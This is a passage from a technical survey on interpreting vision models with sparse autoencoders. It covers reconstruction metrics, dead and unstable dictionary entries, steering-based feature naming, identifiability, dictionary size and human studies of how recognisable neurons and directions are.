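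where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting all the layer's activations to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. The following rows come from Joseph and colleagues. "MLP output" is what one layer's token-by-token processing adds to the activations, and the other rows concern the full activations after a layer.

| SAE | Variance explained | Original loss | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
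|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, layer 1 | 95% | 1.885 | 1.998 | 7.215 | 97.9% |
| DINO, layer 7 | 98% | 1.885 | 1.869 | 7.169 | 100.3% |
| CLIP class token, layer 11, L1 | 65% | 6.762 | 6.785 | 6.909 | 84.2% |
| CLIP class token, layer 11, TopK | 84% | 6.762 | 6.758 | 6.909 | 103.0% |
| CLIP, layer 11, MLP output | 90% | 6.762 | 6.759 | 6.768 | 135.8% |

The measure can overstate an SAE's quality because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage. In the first row, the SAE scores 97.9% even though the loss rises by 0.113, which lowers the typical probability of the correct answer by about 11%, since $e^{-0.113}=0.89$. In the last row, by contrast, removing the MLP output raises the loss by only 0.006. Dividing by such a small number turns an improvement of about 0.002 over the original model into a score of 135.8%.

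CLIP's losses are also oddly high. A model that gave each of 1,000 categories the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 1000$, or 6.908, and CLIP's original loss is barely lower even though CLIP classifies photographs well. The calculation probably omitted the factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores. If so, the differences between CLIP's losses are artificially small, including any increase caused by the SAE.

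In some layers, the model does slightly better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise but say the mechanism is unclear. A faithful copy would leave the loss unchanged, so the improvement isn't evidence of one. These SAEs were trained and tested on ImageNet, so the reconstruction may keep what is typical of ImageNet's photographs and drop the rest.

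Olson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained new classifiers on SAE entries instead of the original activations. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2 and from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP, but fell from 80.1% to 78.3% for a ResNet. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic pictures, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. This suggests that an SAE trained on photographs loses some of what DINOv2 represents about other kinds of image. The ImageNet gains are weak evidence that the SAE captures everything the model represents, because a new classifier can adapt to whatever the SAE preserves, whereas the model's own later layers can't.

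### Entries that never activate

A dictionary's size overstates how many features it contains, because some entries never activate. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained an SAE with 163,840 entries on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million images. Only about 58,000 entries ever activated, and the SAE explained 88% of the variance. Daujotas suspected that the SAE needed more training data.

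The post does not report how many entries are active per image. Joseph and colleagues later counted 122,631 per image in an SAE that they attribute to the same post. If only 58,000 entries are ever active, that count is either wrong or based on different inputs or definitions. The 88% is therefore hard to interpret, because it would be impressive with a few dozen active entries but would mean very little with more than 100,000.

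Dead entries don't necessarily mean features are missing. In one set of Prisma's SAEs for CLIP's class token, only 2.5% of the 49,152 entries are alive in layer 2, yet they explain 96% of the variance. In layer 10 nearly all are alive, but they explain only 74%. This makes sense because the class token gathers information about the image as it passes through the layers. Early on it varies little between images, so a few entries are enough.

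The number of entries an SAE uses can also depend partly on how the activations are preprocessed, so it can't be read as the number of features in the model. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 SAEs on two image generators. One explained 99.97% of the variance while using 1.5% of its entries. Subtracting the average activation before training generally brought more entries into use. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) found fewer than 1,000 entries in use in SAEs trained on the generator FLUX without rescaling the activations, probably because a few directions contained most of the variance.

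A common remedy is to train dead entries to reconstruct what the active ones miss. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the study that annotated 6,600 transformer features, did this by adding a second loss. This makes the dictionary more complete only if a dictionary entry can represent some of what was missed.

### Missing features or noise

A remainder of 10% would be harmless if it were noise, but it could contain thousands of rare features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features and made each sample from about 20 of them. Some features were thousands of times more common than others. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 entries and 20 active at a time.

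All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The data contained no noise, so the unexplained variance came entirely from features the SAEs missed or estimated badly. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only three of 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than this data, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance without recovering most of the features.

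An SAE can also spend many entries on one common feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this lowers the loss. Suppose a continuous feature, such as the angle of a curve, is present in 10% of patches, and dividing its range among $n$ entries leaves an error of $1/n$ each time. Adding one more entry reduces the average error by

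$$0.1\left(\frac1n-\frac1{n+1}\right).$$

An entry for an unrelated feature that is present in one patch in 10,000 reduces the average error by at most 0.0001. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the SAE therefore reduces its error more by giving the common feature 32 entries before giving the rare one any. The imbalance is much worse if the error falls more slowly with $n$. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million entries represented only 3 million features. They leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, and in some of their toy cases extra entries soon stopped helping.

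Researchers have analysed the remainder most closely in language models. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) tried to predict the error $h-\hat h$ from $h$ with a linear formula, because a feature missing from the dictionary stays in the error, where such a formula can often detect it. The formula predicted about half of the error. The other half seemed to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn, and SAEs trained on it did worse. It still caused a proportional share of the increase in the model's loss.

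*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists other possible sources of an SAE's reconstruction error. Some information may be spread densely across a layer, whereas SAEs assume that each feature is active only occasionally. Some of the error comes from imperfect training. The activations may also lie on curved surfaces that a few straight directions can't follow. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) found signs of this curvature in 844 SAEs on two language models.

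Vision research seems to have no comparable decomposition, but there is indirect evidence. When Daujotas generated pictures from rebuilt CLIP embeddings, the pictures lost some of their aesthetic quality, and adding the remainder back restored it. So at least some of the 12% affected how the pictures looked and was not just noise. The same information could be useless for naming objects, which would fit Prisma's finding that classification sometimes improves without the remainder. A catalogue of features could then include nearly everything needed to recognise a car while leaving out much of the photograph's lighting and style.

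### Checking entries against labels and random controls

Low error doesn't mean that an entry corresponds to anything people would recognise. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE entries with labels people gave to photographs of birds and everyday scenes. For each label, they looked for up to three entries that together were active on the images with that label. Allowing several matters because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one entry for stripes and another for bellies.

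A match could still come from things that merely occur together, so the team used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or a striped belly. The score for such pairs is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the entries for the added attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "striped" entries switch on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" entries switch off 40 times and on 5 times. The score is then 0.55 − (−0.35) = 0.90, out of a possible 2.

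SAEs trained on CLIP scored clearly higher than an untrained SAE or random activations, which both scored near zero. This is good evidence that some entries follow the named attributes. The monosemanticity score from the 2025 CLIP study, however, barely differed between the three conditions. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all entries, which its inventors hadn't intended, so the result doesn't refute the inventors' comparison of individual entries with neurons. But a high average for a whole dictionary is weak evidence that the SAE learned anything.

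All the SAEs matched the labels much less well than linear classifiers trained directly on CLIP's embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain the information, but no group of three dictionary entries captures it well. It may be in the remainder or spread over many entries. Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. For TopK SAEs on birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 entries, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. If this holds more widely, enlarging a dictionary to make it more complete can make its individual entries less reliable.

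As a different control, Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the SAE random during training. On language models, these SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. But the most successful version only required each direction to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start. Each direction could therefore move by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom in a space of thousands of dimensions, so calling these entries random is an overstatement. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that SAEs with fixed random directions explained less variance on DINOv2 and SigLIP than trained ones, even with more active entries. Learning the directions therefore improves reconstruction in these models, although a second training run may learn different ones.

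The most troubling control randomises the model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Descriptions of the entries, written by a language model, often predicted activations about as well as descriptions of entries from trained models. A network that has learned nothing can therefore yield an interpretable dictionary, presumably because some of the text's structure survives random processing. However, entries from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words or word fragments at every depth, whereas entries from the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

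There seems to be no published equivalent for SAEs on a vision network with random weights. Such a network might well yield entries for edges, colours and simple textures, since photographs are full of these and random filters preserve many of them. An entry for "blue" would then be poor evidence of what a trained model had learned, much weaker than an entry that responds to wheels of any colour, size and angle.

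### Naming entries by steering

Because the dictionary has thousands of live entries, researchers typically use a model to name each one from the images that activate it most. These images often have other things in common besides the feature, so the names can be wrong.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this by not using the images. They give a vision-language model a blank white picture and add one entry's direction $d_i$ to the activations at every position in a layer of its vision encoder:

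$$h'=h+\alpha\,d_i.$$

They then ask the language model what it sees. For one entry, the top images had led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with small, dark berries. The method also revealed textures and repeating patterns, along with entries for depth and perspective that earlier researchers had thought were unique to DINOv2.

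Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 entries on which the two methods' scores for locating the feature differed most. When the naming model was given the top images with a heat map of where the entry was active, it often described an animal although steering pointed to the background. This happened with 42% of the entries for InternVL3, one of the two encoders. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced this to 6% without any steering, so much of the bias comes from showing the naming model irrelevant parts of the picture.

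Steering alone produced worse names on most measures. In one test, an image generator drew pictures from each name, and the team checked how often these pictures activated the entry more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, the other model, the rate was 68% for steering, 79% for top images with heat maps, and 84% for a combination of the two. A blank picture with the same direction added everywhere is unlike any real input, so the language model may misinterpret it. Even with the best of the three names for each entry, only about 5,000 of the 7,690 live entries passed the team's quality thresholds.

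In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) turn the steered activations back into pictures, so that a viewer can see what changes when an entry becomes stronger or weaker. They add only the change along that entry's direction to the original activations, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the pictures. To test the explanations, they ask GPT-5.6-Terra which of two new images activates an entry more, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The vision model represents the two images in each pair similarly, but the entry's activation differs greatly between them.

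| Evidence shown (DINOv3) | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and steered pictures | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Steered pictures raised accuracy a little on birds and cars but lowered it on ImageNet. Ordinary images with low activations helped more, perhaps because they show where a feature stops applying. The written descriptions did worst on birds and cars, only 12 or 13 percentage points above guessing. Gu and colleagues note that many of these features are hard for people to put into words. A catalogue may therefore need example images, as well as names, for features that distinguish similar birds or cars.

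## Whether repeated extraction gives the same features

An SAE begins training with random weights, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. To test how stable the features are, researchers have repeated the extraction with new random weights, with a larger dictionary, on other networks, and on networks at earlier stages of training.

### Pairing up two dictionaries

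Dictionary entries come out in an arbitrary order, so entry 17 in one run need not correspond to entry 17 in the next. Researchers therefore compare the entries' directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the entries one to one to maximize the sum of the cosines.

Suppose the first run has entries for windows, wheels and fur, the second has entries A, B and C, and the cosines are as follows (all invented):

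| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| windows | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| wheels | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| fur | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

B is the closest match for both wheels and fur, but it can be paired with only one of them. Pairing wheels with B leaves C for fur, and the total cosine is 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.15 = 1.90. Pairing wheels with C and fur with B gives 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.70 = 2.40, so the algorithm selects this matching. The usual stability score is the average cosine of the matched pairs, here 0.80.

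### A new random start

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on several vision models, four times each, changing only the random seed. On DINOv2, with 2,000 entries, the average cosine between paired entries from different runs was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.71 for one with an L1 penalty. Chance can't explain these scores, since a random direction in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.12 with the closest of 2,000 others. Fel and colleagues read a score near 0.5 as meaning, roughly, that half the entries recur and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.54 if every pair were 57 degrees apart, in which case no entry would have recurred exactly.

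Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that stability also varies a lot with details of SAE training, such as how the weights are initialised. They got a score of 0.84 for a 4,096-entry TopK SAE on DINOv2.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour, because two entries can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* therefore compared what the entries do. The study removed one entry's contribution from a layer, recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, and then did the same with the matched entry from another run, which gave a change $\delta'$. The removal carries over if

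$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A matched entry whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes.

| Model and layer | Entries | Active per token | Matched pairs that pass | Entries that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
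| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the study shuffled the matches, so even 12% is far above chance. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely aligned directions failed. Most entries in that dictionary are specific to one run, at least in their effects.

The SAEs with the most active entries did worst. The table can't show that this is the cause, because the SAEs also differ in layer and model. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs with different limits on the number of active entries. With a limit of 64, about 64% of features were stable across seeds, compared with 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. If this holds for vision models, it is a problem for completeness, since some SAEs for CLIP needed hundreds of active entries to reconstruct the activations well.

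### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE's directions can point anywhere, including places where no real activation lies. Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE, in which every entry must be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of tokens is impractical, so they first grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres $c_j$:

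$$d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j+r_i,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1.$$

A relaxed version adds the small correction $r_i$, which lets its features fall slightly outside the range of the averages. On DINOv2, this version raised the stability score from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary TopK SAE.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) casts doubt on this solution, which had seemed to have almost no drawbacks, by examining where training starts. The archetypal SAE's entries begin exactly at cluster centres, and every run uses the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits and gave an ordinary SAE the same starting entries.

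| SAE | Average cosine between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.57 | 57% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 54% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.93 | 57% |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was the most stable of the three, so the averaging constraint wasn't needed. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts, but only on a language model. The archetypal dictionaries moved closer together during training but ended about twice as far apart as those of ordinary SAEs.

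The test covered only one class of photographs and one language model, and the constraint might do better in other settings. Even then, when two runs start from the same dictionary, their agreement at the end is no evidence that the model's activations forced them to agree. A shared start could still be a useful convention for research groups that want to discuss the same list of features.

Fel and colleagues also have evidence for their method that doesn't involve comparing runs. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 kinds, and checked whether they could detect each object from a single entry. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% with the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% with the TopK SAE. With 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the TopK result is quite poor.

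### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A method is identifiable if, given unlimited data, every run would reach the same answer. For SAEs, Nelson and colleagues require runs to learn nearly the same dictionary, ignoring the order and sign of its entries, and to give matched entries nearly the same activations on every input.

Even a perfectly stable dictionary can fail the condition on activations. Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary with four entries:

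$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=(0,\,1),\quad d_3=(0.8,\,0.6),\quad d_4=(0.6,\,0.8).$$

The activations (1.4, 1.4) equal both $1.4\,d_1+1.4\,d_2$ and $d_3+d_4$. Both descriptions are exact and use two entries, so they are equally good under a TopK SAE's training objective. One run could describe the image with entries 1 and 2, and another with entries 3 and 4.

The trouble is that these entries are too alike to be told apart in combination. A condition called restricted isometry rules this out by requiring that combinations of entries roughly keep their length:

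$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ holds the dictionary's directions, $z$ is a list of activations and $\delta$ is below 1. Suppose two lists $z$ and $z'$ rebuild the same activations exactly. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and the left-hand inequality gives $(1-\delta)\lVert z-z'\rVert^2\le0$, which is possible only if $z=z'$. The condition has to cover every entry that appears in either list. Checking all combinations in a large dictionary is hopeless, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that the data actually produce.

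Their theorem also assumes that the features occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths. If every photograph with windows also had wheels, no amount of data could show whether windows and wheels are one feature or two. When all the assumptions hold, the difference between the features from two runs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues later checked the main parts of the proofs by computer, found that one assumption was too weak, and replaced it.

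They blame the instability of ordinary SAEs on three things. Activations can't be negative, so a feature and its opposite need separate entries. Training doesn't prevent similar entries from being active together. And the encoder works in a single step, which is often too crude to find the best combination. They fixed these one at a time, with the following results on DINOv2:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between runs | Overlap in active entries (IoU) |
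|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative activations | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With a penalty on similar entries as well | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With a five-step encoder as well | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On artificial data, the last version was almost perfectly stable, with a cosine of 0.999. On DINOv2, it had the lowest error but the least stable dictionary. The other two changes made the SAE somewhat more stable but less accurate, so none of the versions beats the TopK SAE on both stability and accuracy. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that DINOv2's activations aren't sparse combinations of a few thousand directions, in which case the theorem's requirement of a small error can't be met.

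At an overlap of 0.519, roughly 27 of the 40 entries active on a patch have partners that are active in the other run. The remaining 13 or so would have no counterpart in the other run's description of that patch.

### Unstable entries in a stable space

Two runs can capture the same information even when their dictionary entries don't match. For example, one run might describe a plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Each direction is 45 degrees from the nearest one in the other dictionary, but both dictionaries span the same plane.

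In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each dictionary entry reappeared in the other runs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About half the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable entries differed between runs but spanned much the same space. Removing them did far less damage than removing a quarter as many stable entries.

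Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They made 80 features, each with its own direction, and placed another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a given entry for the shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a case, the catalogue should list the plane as one item rather than single out any particular set of directions within it.

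It isn't clear that entries in vision models are unstable only because a second run divides up the same features differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* also tried to reproduce each entry's effect with a weighted sum of all the entries in the other dictionary. At layer 6 of DINOv2, this raised the number of successes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. If the features were the same but divided differently, it should have worked much more often. The two dictionaries could still span the same space, because a weighted sum has to match when an entry is active as well as its direction.

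An entry that recurs across training runs is unlikely to be an accident of one run, and a plausible description doesn't give that assurance. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the entries still scored well, as they had for Heap and colleagues, but the share of stable entries fell sharply.

A feature that every run finds could still be a mistake. If the sparsity penalty rewards a single entry for windows and wheels together, it does so whatever the random seed, so a hundred runs may all return the same misleading entry. A stable result also need not be readable. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) treated the passage of activations through a language model's layers as a process unfolding in time, and proved that a certain list of numbers describing it can be recovered reliably from data. But the directions associated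 with these numbers predicted the effects of interventions less well than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They conclude that identifiability and readability are different properties.

### A larger dictionary

Enlarging a dictionary often replaces one broad entry with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. An entry for wheels might split into entries for car wheels, bicycle wheels and cartwheels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionaries of different sizes approach one canonical list, meaning a list that is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. All their experiments used language models.

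One test of completeness inserts entries from a large SAE into a smaller one. An entry that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates what was already there. Low cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller SAE was a good predictor of new information. By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size, so the larger SAE had not just divided the old entries more finely.

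To test whether entries can be divided, researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It approximated 49,152 directions using 2,304 more basic ones, with about four for each. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein entry may well contain something that these parts don't.

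The pressure for sparsity that can merge windows and wheels into one entry also explains these compounds. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can describe every coloured shape using six entries, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. If it instead has nine entries, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. A larger dictionary has room for all nine, even though they contain no new information.

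A related problem, called absorption, can make an entry that looks sound stay off for some inputs it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for wheels and gains one for bicycles. Bicycles nearly always have wheels, so training can build the wheel direction into the bicycle entry and represent both features with one active entry instead of two. The wheel entry then stays off for bicycles. If the two original directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, the L1 penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this in language models, with features such as "starts with the letter L", and found more of it in larger or sparser SAEs.

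Absorption is worse for a catalogue than splitting. The images that activate the wheel entry most strongly would all still show wheels, so its name would seem right, but the entry would not activate on any bicycle. A reader would have to know the exceptions, which depend on what other entries the dictionary contains.

Evidence from vision models also suggests that dictionary size matters. At layer 11 of DINOv2, halving the dictionary from 6,144 entries to 3,072 raised the share of removals that carried over between runs from 41% to 70%. A larger dictionary can bring entries closer to the weights a network uses to score each category, but it doesn't always. Fel and colleagues measured the cosine between these weights and the best-aligned entry in a TopK dictionary. When the dictionary grew from 512 entries to 32,000, the average cosine rose from 0.13 to 0.29 on a vision transformer but stayed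 at 0.17 on ConvNeXt.

Each of these dictionaries is finite, so none of this refutes a finite catalogue. If splitting were the only difference between the dictionaries, they would be consistent with each other, and choosing a size would only mean choosing a level of detail. Someone who wanted to know whether the model detects wheels could use the small dictionary, and someone studying bicycles could use the large one. According to Cammarata, smaller networks similarly have coarser neurons.

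The evidence from language models does not fit a neat hierarchy. Some entries in large dictionaries have several parents in the small one, some have none, and absorption changes what the broad entries mean. These results count against a single true list with a definite number of features, and they also make it doubtful that lists of different sizes are consistent with each other. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

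### Other networks and earlier stages of training

*Zoom In* claimed universality, meaning that similar features form in different networks. Researchers test this by showing two networks the same images and looking for neurons or entries whose activations rise and fall together. They can't match features by the cosine between their directions, because the coordinates of one network have no meaning in another.

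Li and colleagues matched neurons between pairs of networks, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* recounts. Some neurons had a single partner in the other network, while others matched only as groups that spanned the same space. Dravid and colleagues, in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), found neurons with matching activations in vision networks trained for different tasks, including image generation. Such matches are good evidence that some features aren't peculiar to one network. They don't show how much of each network the shared features cover, and two neurons' activations can also correlate because the neurons respond to different things that often appear in the same photographs.

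Thasarathan and colleagues, in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trained a single SAE on several vision models at once. This method produces a shared set of features whether or not the models have learned the same ones. Evidence that they have would be that the shared features reconstruct each model's activations about as well as a dictionary trained on that model alone, and that each feature is active on the same images in every model.

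Features can also change within one network as it learns. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer for 300 passes through ImageNet, saving versions of it during training. They trained a separate SAE on the class token for each layer of each saved version. To find a feature in another layer or version, they tried both applying its original SAE to the new activations and looking for the best match in the new SAE, then kept whichever gave the higher correlation.

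Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and mostly towards earlier layers. The average shift was about two and a half layers in the regions with the most movement. Movement towards deeper layers never affected more than about 4% of the features at any starting point. The deeper layers also settled sooner and more firmly than the shallow ones. Features tied to a single ImageNet category increased from 70 of the 825 active features after one pass to 461 of 1,406 at the end.

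The last result may partly reflect dictionary size. Each SAE had only 960 entries, too few to have one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. On a version of the data with ten broad categories, the features in later layers were much more specific to a category. Järve and colleagues suggest that the ratio of entries to categories explains the difference.

The study trained only one network for each dataset, and its method can't distinguish a change in the network from a change in the SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same saved version of the network would disagree about many features, so some features that seem to fade or move could reflect only that disagreement. Training several SAEs on each version would show how much features seem to move when the network hasn't changed.

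## Whether people can recognise and describe the features

A dictionary entry can come back in every run and still mean nothing to the people who read it. To test whether people can use an entry to predict activations on new images, researchers borrow methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to controlled images and sounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as

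$$P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation}).$$

The second term turned out to be higher than the 50% that researchers had assumed for years, which is the rate for guessing between two images.

### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most later studies adapted. In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate one channel of InceptionV1, and the other side shows nine that activate it very little. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant picks the photograph they think strongly activates the channel, rates their confidence and then learns the right answer.

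The team had included ordinary photographs only as a simple baseline for feature visualizations, and was surprised that people did better with the photographs. People chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with synthesized images, and close to 50% with no examples. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, experts on such networks did no better than laypeople. With only one strongly activating example instead of the full set, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthesized images.

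Photographs may have an unfair advantage as examples when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should show how the network behaves on real images. That seems right for a catalogue, and the result adds to the doubts that Geirhos and colleagues raised about synthesized images. But the 92% accuracy is close to a best case, because the team chose the most extreme photographs to help people do well. They also say they were often surprised that people found the right answer.

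*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested more than 1,900 people on 767 neurons from nine models. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. With photographs as examples, participants scored around 80% on all nine models, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was then almost a decade old. It had been reasonable to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret, since they have room to give more features a neuron each. Today's largest models are far bigger than those tested, so the finding about scale is mainly of historical interest.

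Zimmermann and colleagues found that the ConvNeXt scored slightly below InceptionV1, which seems hard to reconcile with Cammarata's report that nearly all last-layer neurons become easy to interpret in a modern design. Both results could be true, because Zimmermann and colleagues drew neurons from many layers and showed them briefly to crowd workers, while Cammarata's figure covers only the last layer and comes from people who study neurons professionally.

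Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the test slightly harder by taking the two new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. With synthesized examples, it fell almost to chance. Neurons that had been easy in the original test often became hard. The team considered whether the change was unfair, since a neuron might respond to one thing at its strongest activations and another at weaker ones, but found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. So the 80% result shows that people can recognise the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which is much less than being able to predict its activations.

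The same team estimated that testing every neuron in InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a network that measures how alike two images look (*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, 2023). Its choices matched human ones moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet-50, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but less well in later layers. Using this network on an early layer of another ResNet-50, they found that the images that most strongly activated a direction across many neurons were more alike than those for a single neuron.

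### Answering by elimination

A person can get the forced choice right without any idea of what the neuron detects. If the nine weakly activating images all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, the other photograph must be the answer.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, noticed this shortcut while comparing neurons with directions found by non-negative matrix factorization, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds activations only by adding parts together. To block the shortcut, they chose weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks.

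| Network and test | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, shortcut blocked | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, shortcut blocked | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People found the directions easier than the neurons in all three experiments. The two networks were about equal on neurons, but ResNet-50 was ahead on directions.

This supports a catalogue of directions, but it doesn't show that the neurons hold unrelated features in superposition. For each neuron, the team learned ten directions from the 300 photographs that activated it most and kept the one that was most often the strongest. If a neuron had expanded from responding to one thing to responding to related things as well, as Cammarata proposes, the procedure would pick the most common of them, and people would find that easier to recognise too. The team also notes that it didn't test a dictionary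 learned from a whole layer.

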